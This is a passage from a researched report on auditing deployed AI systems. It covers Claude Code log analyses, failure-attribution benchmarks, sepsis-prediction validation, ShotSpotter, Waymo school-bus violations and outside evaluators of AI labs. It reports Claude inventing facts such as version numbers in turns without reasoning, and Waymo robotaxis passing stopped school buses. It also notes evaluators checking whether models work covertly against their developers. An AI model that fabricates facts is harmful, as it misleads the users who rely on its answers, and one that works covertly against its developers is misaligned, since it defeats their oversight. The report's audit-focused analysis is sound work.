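The readable text was probably a summary of the reasoning, because AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026) states that Claude 4 models return only a summary. Vanik's estimates are therefore in characters of summary, and the full reasoning was longer. This affects the scale more than the trend, since a signature that shrinks by two-thirds still suggests that the full reasoning shrank by about as much. The estimates also depend on Anthropic not having changed the signature's format. After the text disappeared, a customer could still check this by turning summaries back on in Claude Code's settings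 and comparing their length with the signatures. In any case, the main fall happened in February, when the text was still available for comparison.

A more serious objection is that the median block length doesn't measure total reasoning. Anthropic's developer guide, *Thinking*, explains that Claude can reason between tool calls as well as at the start. If it wrote four blocks of 550 characters instead of one of 2,200, the median would fall by three-quarters and the total would stay the same. The median can also overstate reasoning, since Claude produces no block when it decides that a request needs no reasoning, and the worst turns are therefore left out.

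A customer could avoid both errors by measuring whole tasks. Anthropic bills hidden reasoning as output, so the customer can roughly estimate a task's reasoning tokens by subtracting the tokens in the visible text and tool calls from the total output tokens. The customer can also count the turns that have no reasoning block.

Two of Vanik's conclusions don't follow from his own estimates. The first is that the decline coincided precisely with the hiding of the reasoning. Most of the fall in reasoning and in reads per edit came before 5 March, and the estimated length of a block barely changed as the hidden share rose from 0 to 100%.

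The second claim is that Anthropic was rationing reasoning according to how busy its servers were. Vanik noted that the ratio of the highest hourly median to the lowest rose from 2.6 before the text was hidden to 8.8 afterwards. But the increase comes from two night hours with very little data (13 and 50 blocks). Without them, the later ratio is also 2.6.

### What Anthropic's replies settled

Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, replied within days on GitHub and Hacker News (as bcherny). He said that hiding the reasoning changed only the display, not the reasoning or its budget. He said the change made Claude Code faster because Anthropic no longer had to produce summaries for most users, who never read them, and that anyone who wanted the summaries could turn them back on. He also warned that a model analysing local logs might mistake missing text for missing reasoning. His warning doesn't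 refute Vanik's estimate, which relied on the signatures to avoid that mistake.

Cherny confirmed two changes that could have reduced reasoning. Adaptive thinking, introduced with Opus 4.6 on 9 February, let Claude set how long it reasoned. On 3 March, Anthropic lowered the default effort setting to medium. Cherny said the product had shown users a notice about the lower setting. One user replied that he hadn't known about it until the quality of his output collapsed, and that he lost about a day as a result.

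The first date is awkward for Anthropic, and it also complicates the log analysis because it falls inside Vanik's baseline. His "good period" therefore includes time both before and after the new arrangement began.

Cherny's explanation also didn't account for some complaints. Laurenzo told him that no combination of effort settings had changed the behaviour, and another user sent the identifiers of five bad sessions. Cherny read all five transcripts and found in Anthropic's telemetry, the usage data that the software sends to the company, that every request had been set to high effort. Claude had done no reasoning in the turns where it invented facts, such as a version number and a list of software packages, while its answers were correct in the turns with deep reasoning. He suspected that adaptive thinking was giving some turns too little reasoning, and suggested switching it off as a temporary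 remedy. The user who had sent the sessions tried this and soon reported similar failures, but another user said it made a huge difference.

These transcripts are good evidence that something was wrong with those turns, but they can't establish how often Claude makes things up when it skips reasoning. One user picked them because they went badly, and Cherny gave no count of the turns in which Claude skipped reasoning and was right. If Claude skipped reasoning on 1,000 simple turns and got 990 right, someone who looked only at the ten failures would find no reasoning in any of them and couldn't tell that the failure rate was only 1%.

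The central complaint, that Claude Code got worse in March, was correct. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced users' complaints to three of the company's own changes, including the lower effort setting, and reported that its API, the direct route to its models, was unaffected. Cherny had earlier confirmed to a questioner on GitHub that he knew of no internal change that could explain the decline, but the update identified such changes.

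The fall in mid-February remains unexplained, because all three changes came in March or later. Adaptive thinking is an obvious possible cause, given its start date, but the logs can't separate its effect from that of the new model introduced with it. No evidence has emerged that hiding the text reduced the reasoning. Vanik also claimed that subscribers were getting about a tenth of the earlier reasoning because of an undisclosed limit on their plan, but this remains unconfirmed.

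### How long the logs last

Vanik could make these comparisons only because he still had logs from before the decline. Claude Code keeps session transcripts on the user's own machine, and Anthropic sets it to delete them after 30 days unless the user changes the cleanupPeriodDays setting. Willison (2025), who had 379 megabytes of these files by October 2025, described setting the period to 99,999 days, or about 274 years.

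With the default setting, a customer who looked back on 2 April would have had no logs from before 3 March. Reads per edit in Vanik's data had already dropped to 2.5 that week, so the customer would have seen a fall from 2.5 to 1.6 without knowing that the figure had once been above 6. A customer who became suspicious and copied the files on 8 March would have saved everything from 6 February onwards, including the steepest fall. Vanik himself had lost most of his January logs, which held much of the work he considered normal.

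Customers can't rely on the provider's copy either, since Anthropic also keeps commercial customers' data for 30 days as standard. Enterprise customers can set their own retention period for chats, but that setting doesn't cover Claude Code sessions run in the cloud. Nobody can recover data once it expires. Recent versions of Claude Code normally keep transcripts from Anthropic's desktop app regardless of age, so a team that uses both the app and the command line may have a longer record of its work in the app than of its work on the command line.

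Keeping logs for a long time is a privacy risk when the text is sensitive, as injury claims are. An insurer might delete the text on schedule and keep the rest of each record. Before publishing their data, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues similarly removed messages and tool results, replaced users' identities with codes, and kept times, token counts and text lengths. The remaining data is enough to detect shorter answers or slower replies, but not to check last year's drafts against the policy wording.

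### Finding the step that failed

Even if the insurer has kept its logs and knows that a particular claim was handled wrongly, someone still has to find the mistake in what may be hundreds of steps. Several research groups have tested whether language models can do this.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced the standard test, a dataset called Who&When that contains failure logs from 127 systems in which several AI agents work together. For each failure, annotators marked the agent responsible and the decisive step, where the error that caused the failure occurred. A model is given the log and has to identify both. Its agent-level accuracy is the share of failures for which it identifies the right agent, and its step-level accuracy is the share for which it identifies the right step.

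Models are poor at finding the step. In *DoVer* (2025), a later group gave a model the whole log in a single request, with improved instructions that numbered the steps and included the rules the annotators had followed. The numbering helped a good deal, but GPT-5 still found the right step only about 20% of the time. That is clearly better than chance, since a random guess in a 50-step log would be right 2% of the time, but an engineer who followed the model's answer would still start in the wrong place about four times out of five.

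Part of the difficulty may come from the labels in Who&When. *DoVer* re-annotated the cases and checked for wrong labels, failures for which more than one agent or step could fairly be blamed, and faults in the service itself. If an agent tries three approaches and all of them fail, no single step caused the failure. People supplied the labels, so the dataset can't measure how often people are right. It also assumes that the reader of a log already knows the task failed, but an insurer may not find out for months.

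Newer datasets avoid disputed labels by using deliberately caused failures. *ReCast* (2026) describes how the makers of Who&When Pro start with a successful run, insert one error, and keep the result only if the run then fails, so they know which step was responsible. The dataset has 12,326 such failures, with 18 kinds of error. Aegis-Bench, which *Who Broke the System?* (2026) uses, has 9,533 failed runs with 24,843 inserted errors, an average of between two and three per run.

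Inserted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. More importantly for an outside auditor, these tests require identifying only the agent or step that went wrong, not who caused the error. If the insurer's assistant misreads a flood exclusion at step 12, the cause could be a damaged copy of the model, a shortened policy document or an ambiguous clause, and the log entry for step 12 might look the same in all three cases.

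### Setting up a comparison in advance

Much of the uncertainty about the Claude Code logs arose because Vanik had to choose his baseline and his measures after the trouble began. A deployer can learn more from its logs by preparing before anyone complains.

A customer first needs a baseline, which is a record of several weeks of ordinary work with the model label, settings and software version for every request, stored where automatic clean-up cannot delete it. It needs several weeks of data to learn how much its figures vary when nothing is wrong. A customer that logs its software versions can compare the date of any sudden change in its figures with published release dates. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026), for example, lists releases of Claude Code on 17 and 18 April. Anthropic also lets customers export usage measurements to their own systems.

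The deployer should choose two or three measures and write down what size of change would count as an alarm. Vanik's analysis includes about 30. Extra measures add false alarms, just as repeated tests do. If each measure has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 20 independent measures have a 64% chance of giving at least one, and three have a 14% chance. Limiting the chance to 1.7% for each of the three brings the total back to about 5%. A long list is also more likely to include measures based on very few observations. Vanik reported that his own use of the word "simplest" had risen by 642%, based on 19 uses compared with four.

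The insurer should measure the share of drafts that handlers correct, and could also measure how many policy clauses the assistant looks up per claim. Having a second handler check a random sample of uncorrected drafts would help show whether corrections fell because the drafts improved or because handlers read them less carefully.

Live work changes from month to month, so the insurer also needs a fixed set of tasks. It could save 50 past claims with the policy documents as they stood at the time, and run each claim several times a month. A software team has to save a copy of the whole codebase, because an agent's first attempt changes the files that the next attempt would use. If an old version of the harness still runs, the deployer can repeat the tasks in both the old and new versions. If only the new version does badly, the harness is the likely cause. If both do badly, the service is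 probably at fault, although a provider can also change some of an old version's settings remotely.

A comparison group helps with the live figures. Suppose handlers correct 12% of the assistant's drafts before a storm and 20% after it. Another team uses a different model for the same kinds of claim, and its rate rises from 11% to 17%. The estimated effect on the first assistant is:

(20 − 12) − (17 − 11) = 2 percentage points

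Most of the eight-point rise came from the storm. Comparing the two teams works only if the storm made both teams' claims harder by the same amount, so the teams should handle similar claims and their rates should have moved together before the storm. In March 2026, a customer that had used both Claude Code and the direct route to the same models since January could have made a similar comparison of the change in each, because the direct route was unaffected.

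The deployer should keep the raw records as well as the figures it calculates from them, because it can't know in advance which fields it will need. Before March 2026, few customers had reason to store an unreadable signature, but Vanik needed it to estimate the length of each block of reasoning once the text was hidden. Vanik has only summary figures for most of January, so he can't run his phrase list or count unread edits for the weeks when he thought Claude was at its best.

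## Checking vendor AI against real outcomes

A deployer's logs record what an AI system produced, and sometimes what staff did about it, but they seldom record whether the output was right. An auditor can check this by comparing each output with what happened afterwards, such as whether a patient flagged as high-risk fell ill. The auditor needs neither access to the model nor a reference copy of it. The comparison tests the whole system, including any people who are part of it, and can reveal that a system never worked as claimed.

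The best-documented audits of this kind cover systems that predict or detect one thing. Correct and incorrect outputs are easier to define for these systems than for a claims assistant that also writes letters.

### Scoring predictions

Suppose a hospital buys software that gives each patient a risk score for sepsis, a reaction to infection that can make organs fail. Staff get an alert when the score reaches 60. The table shows eight invented patients.

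| Patient | Highest score | Alert | Developed sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | Yes | Yes |
| B | 70 | Yes | Yes |
| C | 60 | Yes | No |
| D | 50 | No | No |
| E | 40 | No | Yes |
| F | 30 | No | No |
| G | 20 | No | No |
| H | 10 | No | No |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis who got an alert, here two out of three, or 67%. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that were right, also two out of three. Lowering the threshold to 40 would catch patient E and raise sensitivity to 100%, but only three of the five alerts would be right.

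The area under the curve (AUC), which researchers also used to compare change-detection methods, covers every possible threshold. Here it is the chance that a patient with sepsis scored higher than a patient without it. The patients in the table form 15 pairs of one patient with sepsis and one without. The patient with sepsis scored higher in 13 of them, so the AUC is about 0.87, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

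Alerts about a rare illness are often wrong, just like alarms about rare changes to a service, and the AUC doesn't reflect this. If the hospital had ten times as many patients without sepsis, with the same spread of scores, the AUC would still be 0.87. But ten patients like C would trigger alerts, and only two of the 12 alerts would be right.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems makes electronic records software for hospitals. In 2018 it released a sepsis prediction model as part of that software, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on records of 38,455 stays by 27,697 adults at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. They compared the model's scores with which patients developed sepsis.

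Epic's sepsis prediction tool had an AUC of 0.63. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* gives Epic's own figures as 0.76 to 0.83. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, about 7% of the total. At an alert threshold of 6, the tool flagged 6,971 stays and caught 843 of the sepsis cases, missing the other 1,709. Its sensitivity was therefore 33% and its positive predictive value was 12%.

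Doctors gave timely antibiotics to most of those 843 patients. That leaves 183 for whom an alert could clearly have made a difference, or one for every 38 alerts.

Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic disputed the findings, saying that the researchers had tested a hypothetical configuration with too low a threshold and that hospitals need to tune the model before using it. The threshold objection doesn't help Epic much, because a higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed even more cases, and the AUC would have stayed the same. The tuning objection is stronger, because Michigan's results may not hold for a model that a hospital has adjusted.

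Epic also cited more favourable evidence. MedCity News (2021) mentions a preprint in which researchers at the University of Colorado's health system found the model more accurate than their existing warning score. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model* reports that, in a sample of 11,500 patients, use of the model was associated with a 4% fall in deaths from sepsis. Neither result contradicts Michigan's, because a model can be less accurate than its maker claims and still improve on the tool it replaces.

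The two sides also defined sepsis differently, with Epic using billing codes. Karandeep Singh, who co-led the Michigan study, accepted that Epic's analysis was correct on its own terms, but he objected that hospitals bill differently and that the codes don't show precisely when sepsis begins. An auditor checking a vendor's accuracy figure therefore needs to know what the vendor counted as a correct prediction.

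Results also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the first model's AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 in external tests. The lowest value is worse than guessing, and the highest matches Epic's best figure.

### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the main differences are that each hospital trains the new version on local records and that it predicts sepsis under a clinical definition called Sepsis-3. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) ran the largest independent test, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which followed 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems after each had switched to the new version. For each health system, they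 found the threshold that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | AUC | Threshold that catches 60% | Positive predictive value | Sepsis cases left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

This time the results broadly agreed with Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. The new version also beat the old one at every site. On the same patients, the old version had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84, and 7% to 14% of its alerts were right.

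The thresholds differ so much that one hospital can't safely copy another's. MetroHealth had the best AUC, but its positive predictive value was lower than Oregon's because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth.

The last column of the table covers patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival, before the hospital had a blood count. Epic advises against relying on the score in that situation, so the researchers excluded these patients. Counting them as missed would lower the score's sensitivity at Michigan from 60% to about 42%.

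The figures in the table count each visit once, so an alert counts as right even if sepsis begins days later. The median Michigan patient had 93 scores, and each was another chance to cross the threshold. When Wong, Currey and colleagues counted a score as right only if sepsis followed within 12 hours, they found that staff would have had to check 21 to 35 alerts to find one case. A hospital can silence repeat alerts to reduce the workload, but this doesn't make the remaining ones more accurate.

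### When an alert changes the outcome

Once staff act on a model's alerts, the outcomes no longer show what would have happened without the alerts. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients will develop sepsis unless treated early. The model raises 240 alerts, 60 of them for those patients, so its true sensitivity is 60% and its positive predictive value is 25%. Doctors respond with early antibiotics, which stop 20 of the 60 from becoming ill enough to meet the definition of sepsis. The records now contain 80 cases, 40 of them with an alert. Measured sensitivity falls to 50% and positive predictive value to 17%, because the 20 patients the alerts helped are now counted as false alarms.

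Alerts can also make a model look more accurate than it is. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as septic only if a doctor ordered a culture and antibiotics around the time the organs began to fail, and an alert can prompt those orders. If alerts prompt them for 30 of the 180 patients with false alarms, and those 30 have organs failing for some other reason, the records will count them as septic. If no cases were prevented, there would be 130 recorded cases, 90 of them with an alert. Measured sensitivity would rise to 69% and positive predictive value to 38%, even though the model had not predicted any more cases of sepsis.

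Wong, Currey and colleagues checked whether the alerts were distorting the records by comparing sepsis rates before and after the switch to the new version, and found no significant difference. This is somewhat reassuring, because the two errors cancel out if the alerts add as many cases to the records as they prevent. But all four systems had already been using alerts from the first version, so the comparison suggests only that the new alerts distort the records about as much as the old ones did, which could be a little or a lot.

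The definition has another blind spot. It leaves out patients whose sepsis nobody treated, so the worst failures never count as missed cases.

Doctors' actions can also affect the score itself. The first version used antibiotics as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, it was no more accurate than a coin toss when researchers used only data from before patients had tests or treatment. The second version depends less on such signs of a doctor's suspicion. Its AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when measured against the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis.

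The cleanest way to check a model is to run it silently at first, recording its scores without showing them to anyone. Wong, Currey and colleagues would have preferred to test both versions this way, but the hospitals relied on the alerts to care for patients.

### A panel of models as a stand-in

Outcomes arrive too late to help a radiologist decide whether to trust an AI product's reading of the current scan. In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) tried to give an immediate answer for a commercial product that looks for bleeding inside the skull. The US Food and Drug Administration had cleared the product, but its maker had not disclosed its design or training data.

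The team trained five models of its own to detect bleeds, as the product does, using 18,370 scans from a public dataset. Each new scan goes to the product and all five models, and the team counts how many of the models agree with the product. If the product reports a bleed, confidence in its answer rises if all five models agree, stays the same if three or four agree, and falls if two or fewer agree. If the product reports no bleed, confidence falls only if all five disagree. The team chose these cut-offs with advice from radiologists, based on how accurate the product had been at each level of agreement.

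They tested the method on 2,919 scans for which they knew the right answer.

| | Product right | Product wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five models agreed with it | 1,479 | 138 | 8.5% |
| At least one disagreed | 848 | 454 | 35% |

Agreement was therefore a useful guide, but in 138 cases the product and all five models were wrong together. The paper lists 117 of these as negative. Its totals add up only if "negative" refers to the product's answer, so these were bleeds that all six models missed. Most of the 138 scans showed very faint bleeding or something that looked like bleeding, such as a calcium deposit. Under the team's rules, unanimous agreement increases confidence, so a radiologist would have been most reassured about these wrong answers.

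Such errors would be rarer in ordinary use. Bleeding was present in 45% of the test scans but only about 17% of scans at the team's hospital. In the test, 12% of unanimous "no bleed" answers were wrong. At the hospital's rate of bleeding, and with the same performance otherwise, that share would fall to about 3%.

The benefit of second looks also depends on how common bleeding is. When 15% of patients had a bleed, reviewing the low-confidence "bleed" answers improved their accuracy by 11% in relative terms, with a false-alarm rate of 0.45%. For "no bleed" answers, the improvement was 1.4% and the false-alarm rate 1.3%, so the extra work would hardly be worthwhile. Both calculations assume that the reviewing radiologist is always right.

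A panel works only if its members make different mistakes from the product. Fang and colleagues couldn't find out whether the product had been trained on the same public scans as their five models. Such an overlap would make shared mistakes more likely. An insurer that used several language models to check its claims assistant would have a similar problem if the models and the assistant all misread the same ambiguous clause.

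The researchers also suggest tracking agreement from week to week. A sudden fall would show that something had changed, though the cause could be the product, the scanners or the mix of patients. The method still needs known outcomes at the start, both to train the panel and to measure how well its agreement predicts accuracy.

### ShotSpotter and the dispatch records

ShotSpotter is a commercial service that uses sensors placed around a city to detect gunfire. Its software flags a suspicious noise and works out where it came from, and then an employee listens to the recording and decides whether to alert the police. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) traced the alerts through the city's own dispatch records to see what officers found, but didn't test the sensors or the software.

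Police responded to 50,176 alerts between January 2020 and May 2021. The records include an outcome for 41,830 of them, and 4,556 of those outcomes were probable gun crimes. That is 10.9% of the alerts with a recorded outcome, or 9.1% of all alerts if none of the 8,346 alerts without an outcome involved a gun crime. Even if all of them did, the share would be 25.7%, so missing outcomes can't explain why most alerts led to no documented gun crime.

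However, an alert can be right without leaving evidence. Someone may fire into the air and leave before the police arrive. Officers closed 29,480 alerts under the code "other police service", which reveals little about what they found. The Inspector General also counted alerts that the database marked as duplicates. If several alerts came from one shooting and officers recorded the crime under only one of them, the success rate would look too low. The 9.1% is therefore better evidence of how often a dispatch produced a documented gun crime than of how often ShotSpotter correctly detected gunfire.

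The records also can't show how much gunfire the service missed, because each one starts with an alert. Emergency calls would be a poor substitute. The Inspector General cites a Brookings Institution estimate that only 12.4% of shooting incidents led residents of Washington, DC, to call 911, and that estimate relied on ShotSpotter data.

To see what officers did after an alert, the Inspector General used dispatch event numbers to match alerts to reports of police stops. Only 1,056 alerts (2.1%) matched at least one stop, and police found a gun in 152 of those cases. The true number of stops linked to alerts was probably higher, because another 1,366 stop reports mentioned ShotSpotter but had event numbers that matched no alert. In a sample of 72 of these reports, 13 referred to a specific alert.

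In ten of the 72 reports, officers cited the general frequency of alerts in the area as a reason for stopping someone or patting them down. False alarms can therefore affect people the police encounter on another day, which a success rate per alert doesn't measure.

The Inspector General concluded that the available data did not clearly show the service's value to the police, but made no recommendations. Eight months before the review came out, Chicago had extended its $33 million contract by two years.

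### Waymo and the school-bus cameras

Drivers in Austin, Texas, must stop when a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Cameras on the buses record violations, which the school district reports to the police. During the 2025–26 school year, the cameras filmed Waymo's driverless taxis passing buses as children got on or off. The district had documented 23 cases by late January 2026, according to *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026). Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025.

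The cameras also let the district check Waymo's repairs. Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026) reports that the district, in a letter of 20 November 2025, said five incidents had occurred that month after software updates meant to solve the problem. Waymo had finished installing its fix only three days before the letter, so some of the cars involved may not have had it. But CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports at least four violations between the November update and late January.

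Waymo filed a recall on 10 December for the software it had already replaced. *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026) puts the number of vehicles at 3,067. The company refused the district's request to stop operating while school buses were running. It said its updates had "meaningfully improved" performance (Lung and Carlson, 2026, *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*). It also said that its cars handle thousands of encounters with school buses each week, that none of the incidents involved a collision, and that it was confident its cars were safer around buses than human drivers.

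The district's count of violations isn't enough to settle that last claim. A fair comparison also needs how often Waymo cars and human drivers each met a stopped bus, including the times they stopped properly. Waymo may have this figure for its own cars. Its safety chief pointed out that human drivers in Austin had committed more than 10,000 violations a year, but Austin also has far more human drivers than Waymo cars.

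A video of a violation may also fail to show its cause. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) summarises the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary findings on an incident on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car stopped for a bus and prompted a remote worker to confirm whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The bus camera would have recorded the same violation if the car's software had made the mistake alone.

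The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can order recalls, opened its own investigation in October 2025. On 6 November 2026 it replaced this with a "recall query" into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, to assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, but that the total is not public.

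If most violations came after the fix, the problem continued, but the fix may still have had an effect, since the period after it may be longer and the fleet may have grown. For example, if there were 12 violations in the three months before a fix and 18 in the nine months after it, 60% came afterwards, even though the monthly rate halved.

Waymo says it has received no citations since March. That is consistent with a later improvement, although the period includes the summer holidays. As of mid-November 2026, NHTSA's query is open and the agency has made no finding. The NTSB estimated in January that its investigation would take 12 to 14 months, which would put its final report in early 2027.

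### The price of waiting for outcomes

Evidence about outcomes often arrives long after a system is in use. Epic's first model had been available for about three years when the Michigan results came out, and its second for more than three when the first large independent test across several health systems appeared. Hospitals could have tested both on their own patients sooner, but they commonly adopt such tools without doing so. More than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, by Epic's count.

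An insurer could have a shorter wait and still decide many claims before it can check the results. If it handles 500 claims a day and learns about wrong refusals only through appeals that take three months, it will have decided about 45,000 more claims before the first results come in.

Outcome data can miss errors, as when an insurer counts appeals and a claimant accepts a wrong refusal. If one wrongly refused claimant in ten appeals, 100 wrong refusals produce only ten appeals. A fall in appeals could mean that the assistant has improved or that claimants have given up. The insurer can avoid this problem by having adjusters recheck a random sample of refusals.

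A failure may already have hurt someone by the time an outcome reveals it. A lawyer for the Austin school district described a Waymo car passing a stopped bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. A silent trial before launch avoids this harm because nobody acts on the system's mistakes, but it tests only the version the provider was running at the time.

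## Records and assurances supplied by the provider

An insurer that waits for appeals to reveal faults may learn of one months after it begins, while the provider may have a record of the cause from the first day. Providers can supply evidence ranging from the name of a model to a mathematical proof about a single answer. Most of what customers get today is weak evidence, closer to the model's name than to a proof.

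### Names and notices

Hosted services usually return the name of the model with each answer. The provider's software adds the name, so it shows only which model the provider claims to have run.

A change notice is more useful because it gives a date, but a provider can announce only the changes it knows about, so it cannot give advance notice of serving faults.

Some providers also identify the system behind the model. In November 2023, OpenAI introduced a field called system_fingerprint, a code for the configuration that produced an answer, so that customers could see when a change on OpenAI's side might affect their results. A new code is good evidence of a change, since a provider has little reason to report one that didn't happen. An unchanged code is weaker evidence that nothing changed, because the provider decides which changes alter it, and a faulty machine could give bad answers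 under the same code. The insurer could store such a code with each draft at almost no cost.

Status pages cover faults as well as planned changes, but early notices can contain very little detail. OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) went up at 11:02 on 27 October. Eight minutes later it listed three affected routes into the service and described a "potential issue" under investigation. It didn't give the cause or the share of requests affected, or specify whether answers were wrong or merely slow. If the insurer's handlers had complained that morning, the notice would have been a good reason to suspect the service before the harness, but nobody could have used it to work out which drafts to recheck. OpenAI also warns on the page that its availability figures are averages over all customer tiers, models and types of error. A fault that ruins one customer's work may barely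 affect these averages.

### Audit reports and certificates

Corporate customers often ask a cloud company for a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm assesses the company's internal controls. For a Type 1 report, the firm assesses the design of the controls on a particular date. For a Type 2 report, it also tests whether they worked over a period of months. Every SOC 2 report covers security, but the company chooses whether to include "processing integrity", which concerns whether a system processes data completely and accurately. Processing integrity is the part closest to the insurer's question, so the insurer should check whether the report includes it.

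ISO/IEC 42001 is a 2023 international standard specifically for AI. A certificate under it means that an outside body has checked the organisation's system for managing AI, including how it assesses risks and assigns responsibility for them.

These documents can establish facts that output tests cannot, for example that engineers need approval before they change a live service and that somebody records each change. But an approved change can still do damage, and neither document measures how often a model reads a household policy correctly. A report on last year's controls also provides no evidence about a fault that began this week.

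### Evaluators inside the company

An outsider who works in the provider's office can see much more. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that external evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

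The companies and the evaluators then had to agree on terms. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express, cites two people familiar with the talks who said that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said that it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. Both companies worry about trade secrets, but readers may need that same information to judge a model's risks.

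Later in October, Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* lists three levels of access that Anthropic is developing, with METR at the highest. OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks.

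| Evaluator | Company | Task | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six staff with company hardware and office space; Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto findings |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Lowest level of access; needs approval to publish |
| Faculty, part of Accenture | Anthropic | Model evaluations and adversarial testing | Anthropic pays; details unsettled in October |
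| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models work covertly against their developers | Six staff for four months; two public reports |
| METR | OpenAI | Alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Two separate assessments |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The internals of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

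OpenAI's assessors can get access to unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems when their task requires it. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that this access is much narrower than an employee's. She said that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to staff and that none can read the company's internal chat. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

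The right to publish also has limits. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the conditions of its work an essential part of the deal. Under terms quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may redact confidential evidence but may not redact a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. That gives readers some warning of what is missing, which they would not get if the company could edit the report freely.

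Readers still have to trust the evaluator, so the evaluator's independence matters a great deal. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) assesses part of a risk report that Anthropic published in February. The risk report relied substantially on evidence that the public can't see, such as internal tests and a staff survey, and METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to withhold it. Independence is hardest to establish for Faculty, whose parent company has run a joint business group with Anthropic since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have significant other business with the companies they assess.

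These projects should produce better evidence about whether a developer's safety claims are true, but they will do little for the insurer. None of the announced tasks includes checking whether customers get the model they pay for, and METR can't access customer data at Anthropic, so it can't see the insurer's drafts.

### Recomputing an answer

Someone who has the model's weights can check a provider's answer by running the same request themselves, but the results rarely match exactly, even if the provider is honest. Cai and colleagues sent 100 queries to commercial hosts of two open models, with random sampling turned off, and none of the answers exactly matched those from their own copies.

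The cause is the same rounding noise that disturbs log probabilities. Suppose a computer keeps four digits and adds 1,000, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts from the left, it rounds 1,000.4 to 1,000 twice and ends with 1,000. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1,000.8 and rounds that to 1,001. *Hawkeye* (2026) identifies this kind of addition, inside specialised units on the chip, as a main source of the differences between runs. The order of addition depends on the chip, the software and the server's other requests. A tiny difference in one token's score can change the next word and everything after it.

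Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, found a way to tolerate this noise. Serving software doesn't choose tokens by true chance, but generates random numbers from a starting number called a seed. Anyone who knows the seed can generate the same numbers. A common method gives each token i a total and picks the token with the highest one:

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ

Here ℓᵢ is the model's score for the token, T is the temperature and gᵢ is the random number that the seed produces for it. The verifier feeds the original prompt and the provider's whole answer through a trusted copy of the model, and calculates these totals at every position. It then compares its own preferred token with the one the provider returned:

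δ = z(verifier's token) − z(provider's token)

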